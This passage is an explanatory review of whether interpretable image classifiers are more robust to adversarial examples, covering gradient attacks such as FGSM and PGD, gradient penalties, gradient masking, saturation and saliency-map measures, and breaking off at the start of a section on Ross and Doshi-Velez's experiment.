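# Are more interpretable neural networks more robust to adversarial inputs? The evidence from input-gradient regularisation

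## What is claimed, and what the words mean

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label the picture might carry. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can often make such a network give a wrong label, and even experts struggle to say why it gives the labels it does. Researchers call a network adversarially robust if it resists such changes, and interpretable if people can understand why it gives its labels. For a long time they treated the two properties as unrelated, but since about 2017 some have argued that a network people can understand better is also harder to fool.

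*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on interpreting the insides of neural networks, states the claim most bluntly: "More interpretable DNNs [deep neural networks] are more robust to adversaries." Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, repeated the point in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP: "more robust networks are more interpretable and vice versa."

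That "vice versa" joins two separate claims, "robust networks are interpretable" and "interpretable networks are robust", and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For the second claim, Räuker and colleagues cite another survey, on the robustness of explanations, and eleven papers that they describe as regularising the input gradients of networks to improve robustness. They add a few results on other techniques, such as imitating the human visual system. The eleven papers are the main evidence, and judging them requires some technical terms.

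### A small classifier and its attackers

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It has three convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 100 filters. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the network returns ten scores, one per digit. After ordinary training, it labelled every unaltered test digit correctly. When an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 0.05, accuracy fell to 53%. It fell to 4.5% at 0.1 and to zero at 0.2.

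An adversarial example is an altered input, such as an image of a digit, that the network labels wrongly. Robust accuracy is the network's accuracy under attack, and it means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A goal can be untargeted, such as getting a 7 labelled as any other digit, or targeted, such as getting it labelled as a 3.

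An attacker's capability is usually defined as a limit on the size of the change, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and ℓ0 is the number of pixels changed. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 but an ℓ2 distance of 8.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in all three. A network can therefore be robust to changes limited in one norm but not to changes limited in another. Limits also differ between datasets. Boopathy and colleagues train with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 (about 0.03) on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and 0.003 on a subset of the larger ImageNet collection.

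Most attacks start from the input gradient. Let *L* be the loss, the number that training pushes down, which is large when the network gives the true digit a low probability. Differentiating *L* with respect to each pixel yields 784 numbers, and each one is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

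Every pixel moves by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the image back within the allowed distance whenever a step takes it outside. The number of steps matters. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) uses a five-step attack, while Boopathy and colleagues use 200 steps, but both results are called PGD accuracy.

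FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the gradients of the network under attack. An attacker without access to those gradients can train a separate digit classifier, perhaps on labels collected by querying the target, and then try adversarial examples made for that classifier on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works.

The same 784 numbers can also be arranged in a 28-by-28 grid and drawn as a picture. This picture is a gradient map, the simplest kind of saliency map, and it highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the loss most. Some researchers differentiate the predicted class's score instead of the loss. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score gradients, so findings about one should mostly carry over to the other.

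The input gradient is used both to explain a network's predictions and to attack them, as Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. This makes the claim plausible, but it also makes the evidence hard to interpret. A training method that reshapes the input gradient changes both the saliency map people see and the information the attacker relies on. If the gradient becomes less useful to the attacker, the network can look robust even when it isn't.

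Researchers call that situation gradient masking. For example, training may leave the digit classifier so certain of its labels that the loss is almost flat around each image. The gradient is then close to zero, so FGSM has no useful direction to follow, but a misclassified image may still be close by, and a transfer attack may find it. Boopathy and colleagues check for two warning signs: attacks don't succeed more often when larger changes are allowed, and a one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.

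The standard defence, against which researchers compare most others, is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, it minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice an attack such as PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximum, afresh at each step of training. Networks made this way are also where people first noticed unusually clear gradient maps in many cases, which is one reason the two claims are so easy to run together.

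### Five meanings of "interpretable"

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method, roughly, as any process that describes a system's computations in terms people can understand. Because this defines a method, it does not establish what makes one network more interpretable than another, and the papers on robustness use at least five different criteria for that. The survey also excludes maps of input importance, although most of the eleven papers are about such maps. Räuker and colleagues do acknowledge that some of the results come from outside the kind of interpretability they review.

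Most often the word refers to the look of the gradient map. An ordinary network's map tends to resemble static, while in a "sensible" map a person can make out the strokes of the 7. The cheapest measurement is to look. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, follow the gradient uphill towards a chosen class and judge by eye whether the resulting picture resembles that class. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replace the eye with a number, the alignment between the image *x* and the gradient of the predicted class's score Ψ:

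$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

Dividing by the gradient's length ensures that shrinking the gradient alone does not change the score, so the score depends on whether the map has the same pattern as the picture. This is a reasonable stand-in for "looks sensible", though its inventors admit it has gaps. Black pixels have the value 0, which cancels whatever the map shows there, so correctly marking the empty space that separates a 3 from an 8 earns no credit and even lowers the score slightly by increasing the denominator. Recoding the colours or shifting the brightness scale also changes the score.

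A map can also look sensible and be wrong about the network. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, give the example of two older techniques, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, whose sharp pictures turned out to be partial reconstructions of the input, unrelated to the network's decision. They therefore test maps by removing pixels. In Remove and Retrain, they rank the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image by the map, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with a constant value, train new networks on the damaged images and record how far accuracy falls. If the top-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, accuracy should fall further than with a random ranking. Keep and Retrain replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good map should preserve accuracy. The score in both cases is the area between the map's accuracy curve and the random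 one. It measures how informative the map is, regardless of how it looks to a person.

Sparsity is a separate desirable property of a map, because twenty lit pixels are easier to take in than all 784. A computer can measure it without human judges, for instance by counting the pixels above a threshold. The Gini index, borrowed from economics, needs no threshold. It is 0 when every pixel has an equal share of the total and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of it. But a sparse map can be uninformative, for example if it lights the same twenty pixels in the corner for every digit. Sparse maps are also not the same as sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero. According to Räuker and colleagues, one study of pruned networks found no gain in the interpretability of individual neurons.

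Other researchers care whether the explanation is stable. In this case the attacker targets the map, looking for a tiny change to the image that reorders which pixels seem important. Boopathy and colleagues compare the order of importance before and after such an attack using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and average it over 200 test images. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, train networks directly to produce stable maps.

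A map that never changes is perfectly stable but explains nothing, so stability alone does not make a map a good explanation. Stability does bear on the labels if the values in a class's map add up to that class's score, because the label then cannot flip unless the maps change too. Boopathy and colleagues use this to prove that a confident prediction cannot flip without a sizeable change in the maps. Whether stable labels and stable explanations go together in general remains contested, as the title of *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) suggests.

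All of these measures concern maps drawn over the input. In a fourth sense, a network is interpretable if people can name its internal features. In the digit classifier, one neuron might respond to a horizontal bar near the top, as in a 5 or a 7. Researchers test such guesses with network dissection. They take images in which people have labelled the regions that show each concept, find where the neuron is active, and divide the area where neuron and concept overlap by the total area that either covers. A score near 1 means the name fits. Many neurons fit no single name because they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

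Finally, some networks are interpretable by construction. A prototype network labels an image of a 7 by its resemblance to stored examples, which it can display. A concept bottleneck network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "has a horizontal bar", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. Designers mostly claim these networks are interpretable because of their architecture, and the useful measurements test whether the network uses the explanation it displays. Sometimes it does not, as when Räuker and colleagues describe "leakage", in which information that the bottleneck should block gets through.

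A network can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. A network with a clear gradient map can still have polysemantic neurons, and a bottleneck network whose concepts are perfectly legible may have a noisy gradient map. The general claim covers all five senses, but the eleven papers deal almost entirely with maps.

### Four ways the two could be linked

If someone trained fifty digit classifiers and found that the ones with clearer gradient maps also had higher robust accuracy, there would be at least four possible explanations.

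One claim is that interpretability causes robustness. Noack and colleagues give the most careful argument for this, though they offer it as a conjecture. A robust network needs small gradients so that an attacker's change has little effect, but it must still respond to its input enough to classify ordinary images correctly. Because its sensitivity is limited, it does best to respond to features that people recognise and that a tiny change cannot reverse. If a network responds only to the strokes of the 7, an attacker has to repaint the strokes to fool it. Testing the conjecture means altering the map while keeping everything else the same, then attacking the network.

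The effect of interpretability on robustness is hard to isolate. Interpretation Regularization, for example, takes its target maps from adversarially trained networks and also pushes the gradient to be small. Any resulting robustness might come from the clearer map, from something inherited from the robust network that supplied the targets, or from the smaller gradient.

Alternatively, robustness may cause interpretability. According to Noack and colleagues, this was the reasoning of Tsipras and colleagues, who were among the first to remark on the clear maps of adversarially trained networks. They argued that a network that withstands small changes must have learnt features that those changes do not affect. Human vision is also unaffected by them, so the network ends up using features closer to those that people use. If so, clear maps should appear in robust networks however they became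 robust. Kaur and colleagues therefore turned from adversarial training to randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging its scores over many noisy copies of the image. If robustness is the whole explanation for clear maps, producing them by other means would not make a network robust.

Alternatively, a third factor could produce both robustness and interpretability, and smoothness is the leading candidate. If a classifier's scores change slowly and steadily as the pixels change, a small change to the image cannot alter them much. The gradient will also be similar at nearby images, which should remove much of the noise from the gradient map. Penalising the input gradient pushes a network towards smoothness, so it could produce both robustness and clear maps without either causing the other.

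Kim and colleagues propose another possible third factor, the tilt of the boundary between two classes. They conjecture that in an ordinary network the boundary tilts along directions in which real images hardly vary. It therefore passes very close to the images, and the shortest way across it leads to pictures unlike any real one. Adversarial training would remove the tilt, so crossing the boundary would take a longer step. The gradient, which is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, would then point towards realistic images of the other class. They checked this only on a two-dimensional toy dataset. One could tell a third factor from direct causation by comparing networks that are equally smooth, or whose boundaries are equally tilted, but whose maps differ.

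The last possibility is that there is no single relationship, and the answer depends on the measure. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019) give an example from outside image recognition in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*. They studied a network that detects attacks on computer systems by reading the sequence of data packets. An attacker could fool the detector by manipulating some packet features that the usual importance measures ranked as unimportant. Those measures adequately explained the detector's accuracy but were useless for finding its weak points, so the researchers had to introduce a separate measure called feature sensitivity.

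More than one of these can be true at once, but they lead to different advice. If interpretability causes robustness, then paying people to mark the important pixels in training images is a security measure. If robustness causes interpretability but not the reverse, or if smoothness causes both, the money is better spent on adversarial training or on making the network smoother.

### The eleven papers

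Eight of the survey's eleven references have already come up. The other three that Räuker and colleagues list are Finlay and Oberman's *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Du and colleagues' *Fighting Adversarial Images with Interpretable Gradients* (2021), and Sarkar and colleagues' *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021). The table groups all eleven by the question they bear on.

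| Paper | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | Penalty on the size of the input gradient | Accuracy under attack, including transfer attacks; people's reactions to the adversarial examples | The claim |
| Finlay and Oberman | Penalty on the input gradient, in a scalable form | Adversarial robustness | The claim |
| Noack and colleagues | Gradient maps pushed to match target maps and stay small | Accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | The claim |
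| Boopathy and colleagues | Penalty on how far explanation maps move under attack | PGD accuracy; stability of the maps | The claim |
| Mangla and colleagues | Training images shifted according to saliency maps or object outlines | Accuracy under five-step PGD and other attacks | The claim |
| Du and colleagues | Interpretable gradients as a defence | Resistance to adversarial images | The claim |
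| Sarkar and colleagues | Training curriculum guided by a teacher network | Adversarial robustness | The claim |
| Etmann and colleagues | Strength of a gradient penalty | Alignment of map and image, against distance to the nearest adversarial example | The converse |
| Kim and colleagues | Strength of adversarial training | Accuracy after removing pixels and retraining | The converse |
| Kaur and colleagues | Randomised smoothing | Look of images made by following the gradient | The converse |
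| Hartl and colleagues | Adversarial training; removal of features an attacker can alter | Distance an attacker must move the input; importance of features | Neither |

The list fits its description only loosely, because five of the eleven papers do not penalise the input gradient. Three of these, by Kim et al., Kaur et al. and Hartl et al., use entirely different defences. Mangla et al. use saliency maps to construct altered training images, and Boopathy et al. penalise changes in class activation maps, which come from the network's last convolutional layer.

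More seriously, three of the papers address the converse claim, that more robust networks are more interpretable. Etmann et al. use a gradient penalty, but only to vary robustness. They increased its strength from 10 to 180,000 to obtain sixteen MNIST networks of differing robustness, then asked whether the more robust ones had better-aligned maps. Kim et al. and Kaur et al. also start from a robust network and examine its gradients. The survey has a separate entry for the converse claim, with its own references, and these three papers belong there.

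The remaining seven differ in how directly they test the claim. A penalty on the size of the gradient does not directly reward a clear map; if the map becomes clearer, that is a by-product, and smoothness may explain it. Ross and Doshi-Velez used human subjects to test whether adversarial examples made against their networks also fooled people, which is another sense of "interpretable" and applies to the attacker's images. Mangla and colleagues use the map to perturb training images, so their method is close to adversarial training with ready-made perturbations. Noack and colleagues come closest to testing the claim as stated, because they make the appearance of the gradient map a training target and then measure what happens under attack.

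## What a small input gradient guarantees, and what it does not

Several of the eleven papers train a network to have a small input gradient and expect it to become harder to fool. The reasoning is elementary calculus. Over a short enough distance a smooth function behaves like a straight line, so when an attacker adds a small change δ to an image, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the change, summed over the pixels:

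$$L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\;\approx\;\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i,\qquad g=\nabla_x L(x,y)$$

Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Pixel *i* does the most damage when it moves the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient, and it then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Every pixel has its own allowance, so the attacker can do this everywhere at once. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and FGSM makes exactly this change. Under an ℓ2 limit the pixels share one allowance. The attacker then does best by pointing δ along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Both cases follow one rule:

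$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big[L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\big]\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The *q*-norm is the dual of the *p*-norm. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state the rule as a lemma in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and note that it is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

### A linear example

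The size of the effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the straight-line approximation has no error. Suppose the class margin, the true digit's score minus its closest rival's, is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. If we ignore for now that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who can shift each pixel by up to 0.1 can move the margin by up to 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the attacker can move the margin by at most 0.1 times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. That norm is √784 × 0.01 = 0.28, so the margin moves by at most 0.028. The second limit is far tighter, since shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 covers an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

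If the margin starts at 1, the ℓ∞ attacker needs a shift of 1/7.84, or about 0.128 per pixel, to reach the boundary, and the ℓ2 attacker needs a distance of about 3.6. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that for linear classifiers this ratio of margin to dual norm is exactly the size of the smallest change that flips the label.

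Random noise does much less harm. If each pixel moves by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.028. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their account of adversarial examples on this contrast. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images after FGSM moved each pixel by 0.25. In a separate test, a small neural network's error under FGSM was 89% after ordinary training, 86% after training on random noise of the same size as the FGSM changes, and 18% after training on FGSM examples.

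Whether a gradient counts as small also depends on the number of pixels. The starting weights of a neuron with *d* inputs typically have a size of about 1/√d, which keeps signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. The sizes of *d* such weights add up to about √d, so the damage from a fixed shift per pixel grows with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this holds for many common architectures before training. They then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Ordinary accuracy stayed the same while the gradients and the vulnerability grew with √d, although strong enough adversarial training removed the effect.

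### Double backpropagation

If a large gradient lets an attacker raise the loss, an obvious remedy is to add the gradient's size to what training minimises:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x,y;\theta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is older than the study of adversarial examples in neural networks. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) used it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* to help networks do better on new data, reasoning that a small change in the input should not change the output. Ross and Doshi-Velez kept the penalty, replaced the squared-error loss with the cross-entropy loss that classifiers now use, and tested the result as a defence.

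The name refers to how training works. Gradient descent needs to know how the penalty changes with each weight, and the penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the pixels. Differentiating again gives mixed second derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\|g\|_2^2 \;=\; 2\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial x_i}$$

With 784 pixels and a million weights, there are 784 million second derivatives of the loss with respect to one pixel and one weight, but the software never has to list them. In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes its derivatives. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats those two passes as the forward pass of a network twice as deep, and training backpropagates through that longer network. By Etmann's count, a network with *L* layers needs 4*L* − 1 of the expensive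 layer operations per training step instead of 2*L* − 1, so the penalty roughly doubles the computation. Finlay and Oberman, in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), avoid double backpropagation by estimating the penalty from the loss at two nearby points. Their method still makes two passes: the first finds the direction of the input gradient, and the second treats that direction as fixed and differentiates the estimate with respect to the weights.

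### The same thing as mild adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a defence that looks quite different. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the original image and one for its FGSM version. Substituting the first-order approximation into that average gives

$$\tfrac12 L(x,y)+\tfrac12 L(x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_1$$

For small ε, one-step adversarial training is therefore a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. With an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is on the gradient's ℓ2 norm instead of its ℓ1 norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify this ℓ2 version with double backpropagation, although the original method squares the norm. In practice, squaring makes the penalty act most strongly on the images with the largest gradients and hardly at all on those whose gradients are already small.

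Adversarial training gets the same effect without computing second derivatives. It compares first derivatives at two points, the image and its altered copy, and the difference between them approximates a second derivative.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the correspondence on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one small convolutional network, each with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalty, one-step adversarial training or seven-step PGD training, at a range of strengths, and attacked each copy with PGD. At matching strengths, the penalties and their one-step counterparts gave almost identical gradient sizes, accuracy and vulnerability. Networks with similar average gradient norms were about equally vulnerable, whichever training method was used. The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties also hardly mattered, because the two norms rose and fell together.

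This is good evidence that gradient size matters, though only for very small attacks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the 8/255 that Boopathy and colleagues allow on the same images. The result also complicates the claim that interpretability makes networks more robust. If a gradient penalty is a mild form of adversarial training, then a penalised network that resists attack shows that adversarial training works, which nobody disputes. Any improvement in the network's gradient map might not contribute to that resistance.

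### Penalising the loss or the scores

Some researchers penalise a different gradient. The digit classifier has ten scores, and each has its own gradient over the 784 pixels. Stacked in a table, they form the Jacobian, with ten rows and 784 columns. Jacobian regularisation penalises the sum of all its squared entries. The loss gradient combines the same rows into one:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{k}(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x f_k$$

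Here *f*ₖ is the score for digit *k*, *p*ₖ is the probability the network gives it, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the true digit and 0 for the others. When the network gives a 7 a probability of 0.999, every weight in this sum is at most 0.001 in size. The loss gradient can then be tiny although the ten score gradients are large. A penalty on the Jacobian of the scores still registers them. (A penalty on the gradients of the *probabilities* does not, because probabilities flatten out in the same way as the loss.)

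Penalising the whole Jacobian takes more computation than penalising the loss gradient. With ten classes and ten layers, Etmann's formulas give 19 layer operations for ordinary training, 39 for the loss-gradient penalty and 309 for the straightforward Jacobian penalty. Etmann's algorithm for networks built from piecewise-linear units reduces the last figure to 219. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, developed an implementation that needs less computation and report that the penalty widens classification margins.

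Neither quantity by itself measures the distance to the decision boundary, which depends on the ratio of margin to gradient. Halving all ten scores halves every entry of their Jacobian, but it also halves the margin, so an attack is exactly as hard as before. In training, the ordinary loss keeps the Jacobian penalty from shrinking the scores to nothing, because small margins mean unconfident predictions and a high loss.

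### Curvature

The first-order rule uses the gradient only at the original image. Suppose the loss rises by 50*t*² at a distance *t* from the image in some direction. The gradient in that direction is zero at the image, so the rule predicts no increase in loss. But at a distance of 0.3 the loss has risen by 4.5, which is more than enough to change the label.

Hein and Andriushchenko show what a real guarantee requires. Let *c* be the predicted class and pick any radius *R*. The label cannot change as long as

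$$\|\delta\|_p\;\le\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\displaystyle\max_{\|z-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_q}\right\}$$

The numerator is the margin over a rival class *j*. The denominator is the steepest slope of that margin anywhere within distance *R*. Using the steepest slope in the region makes the result a guarantee rather than an estimate, because a network can have a small gradient at every test image and a very large one close by. The largest gradient in a whole region is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived usable bounds for kernel methods and for networks with a single hidden layer, and note that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

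Researchers partly disagree about how curved real networks are near their images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks made of piecewise-linear units, which divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. An image and its FGSM version usually lay in different regions, and a path in the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' account. That conclusion seems too strong, because counting regions does not measure how much the slope changes between them. If the slope hardly changes, the network's output can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results suggest that the linear term dominates for changes of 0.5%. Neither result settles what happens for the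 larger changes used in most robustness tests.

The penalty reduces gradients at the training images but does not guarantee that they will be small at new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and that the gap was wider for larger images.

### Saturation

A network can also shrink its loss gradient without becoming harder to fool. For example, we can treat the earlier linear classifier, with weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 1, as choosing between two digits, and use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). Multiplying the score by 10 raises the margin to 10, but the boundary, where the margin is zero, doesn't move, so every image keeps its label.

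The magnitude of this loss's slope with respect to the margin is 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.269 at a margin of 1 and 0.0000454 at a margin of 10. The score is also ten times steeper in the pixels at the larger margin, which raises the second figure to 0.000454, so the loss gradient is about 590 times smaller than before. The table shows how both classifiers respond to an attack that shifts each pixel by 0.2.

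| | Original score | Score multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the attack | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | 2.1 | 0.0036 |
| Rise in loss the first-order rule predicts | 0.42 | 0.0007 |
| Actual rise in loss | 0.70 | 5.68 |
| Smallest shift per pixel that flips the label | 0.128 | 0.128 |

The same attack flips both classifiers' labels and raises the second classifier's loss far more, even though the second looks almost invulnerable by the first-order rule. Multiplying the score has made the loss nearly flat around the image and steep a little further out, so saturation is an extreme case of curvature.

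This happens in real networks. Defensive distillation, an early defence, divides a network's scores by a constant during training and removes the division afterwards. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a constant of 50, so removing the division multiplied the trained network's scores by 50. On MNIST, the gradients of their distilled network were so close to zero that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM returned the images unchanged. Adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled it easily.

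A gradient penalty could lead a network into the same trap, because larger scores reduce both the loss and the penalty for an image classified correctly by a comfortable margin. For misclassified images, larger scores increase both. At a margin of −1, multiplying the scores by 10 makes the loss gradient almost 14 times larger. The risk is therefore greatest for a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly, as networks trained on MNIST do.

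A gradient penalty also stops matching adversarial training when the classifier saturates. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the loss under the worst ℓ∞ attack is exactly the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the example with ε = 0.2, the attack reduces the margin from 1 to −0.568, or from 10 to −5.68 if the score is multiplied by 10. Inflating the score therefore raises the loss on real adversarial examples, even though it lowers a gradient penalty computed at the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their adversarial term can also fade once predictions are confident enough, but for a linear classifier this happens only when the margin comfortably exceeds the largest reduction an attacker can cause.

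### The look of the gradient drops out

The first-order rule predicts the rise in the loss from the gradient's norm, whatever the gradient looks like. Randomly shuffling the 784 values of a gradient map that clearly shows the strokes of a 7 would turn the picture to static, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms would stay the same, and so would the predicted rise in the loss.

Noack and colleagues face this difficulty in arguing for interpretable gradients. The attacker moves second, after training has fixed the network, and can choose whatever direction does the most harm. Their first-order analysis therefore gives a reason to make the Jacobian small, and they concede that trying to choose its direction may seem futile. They conjecture, however, that a network's limited sensitivity should be concentrated on features people recognise. For a clear map to improve Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, it would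 have to increase the numerator, giving a larger margin for the same gradient size. That is plausible, because weight on a pixel unrelated to the digit adds to the gradient and contributes nothing reliable to the margin. Most theorems connecting aligned gradients with robustness, though, show the converse, that robust networks have clear maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, go further. They show that for one common kind of map the picture need not depend on the network's predictions at all. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

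$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function *h*(*x*) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, because the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax gain a factor e^(*h*(*x*)), which cancels. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇*f*ₖ to ∇*f*ₖ + ∇*h*, and *h* can be any differentiable function.

For example, let *h* be the sum of the input's pixels, each multiplied by the matching pixel of a faint photograph of a cat. The gradient of *h* is the photograph, so adding a large enough multiple of *h* to every score makes the map for every digit show a cat. If *h* is instead minus the score for 7, the new score for 7 is zero for every input, and its gradient map is blank. The original classifier and these two modified versions give the same answers to the same images, so they have identical robust accuracy under every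 threat model, even though a person looking at their score maps would call only the original interpretable.

This proves that such networks can exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce them. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why score maps tend to have any structure. They note that the scores can also serve as a model of what images of each class look like, with higher scores for likelier images, and suggest that maps are clear when this hidden model is accurate. To test this, they trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network was trained in the ordinary way, one had an extra training term that improved the hidden model, one had a term that damaged it, and one had a gradient penalty. They then generated images by following each network's gradients towards higher scores, and tested whether a separate classifier could recognise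 them. It recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the one with the improved model, 16% from the one with the damaged model and 80% from the one with the gradient penalty. The networks whose images were recognised more often also had clearer maps.

The four networks' accuracy on real photographs varied much less, from 72% to 78%. Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's map to choose unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured how well the *ordinary* network still classified the images. Maps from the gradient-penalised and improved networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Those maps therefore presumably contain a good deal of information about photographs in general. Srinivas and Fleuret did not attack any of these networks, and they leave open whether improving the hidden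 model also makes a network more robust.

Their argument applies to the gradients of single class scores, including those in the alignment measure that Etmann, Lunz and colleagues use. It also applies in part to Jacobian penalties, because subtracting the average score from every score can lower the penalty, and never raises it, without changing any prediction. The argument does not apply to differences between two scores, where *h* cancels, so it does not affect Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which uses only differences.

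The gradients of the loss and of the probabilities also stay the same when the same function is added to all the scores. In the formula for the loss gradient, the weights *p*ₖ − *y*ₖ add up to zero, so the added function's gradient cancels. Two networks that give exactly the same probabilities everywhere must have the same loss-gradient maps. A finding about score gradients therefore may not hold for loss gradients, even though the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the score gradients.

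Networks that give almost the same probabilities can have very different loss gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency ripple to the loss. A ripple 0.001 high that repeats quickly enough can change the gradient at each pixel by 1, and the ℓ1 norm by as much as 784, while changing the loss by at most 0.001. The first-order rule would then predict severe damage from an attack that does almost none. Where the network is confident, its loss gradient is so close to zero that slight noise left over from training can hide any pattern in the gradient map.

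## Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiment with gradient penalties

By 2017 researchers had several techniques for cleaning up an ordinary network's noisy gradient map, such as averaging the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that these techniques hid a weakness in the network. If a map is speckled because the network responds to scattered background pixels, an attacker can exploit those pixels, and smoothing the map leaves the network just as vulnerable. They hypothesised that changing the network itself, by penalising the input gradient during training, would make it both easier to interpret and harder to fool. They published their test of this hypothesis in 2018.

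### Four networks and three attacks

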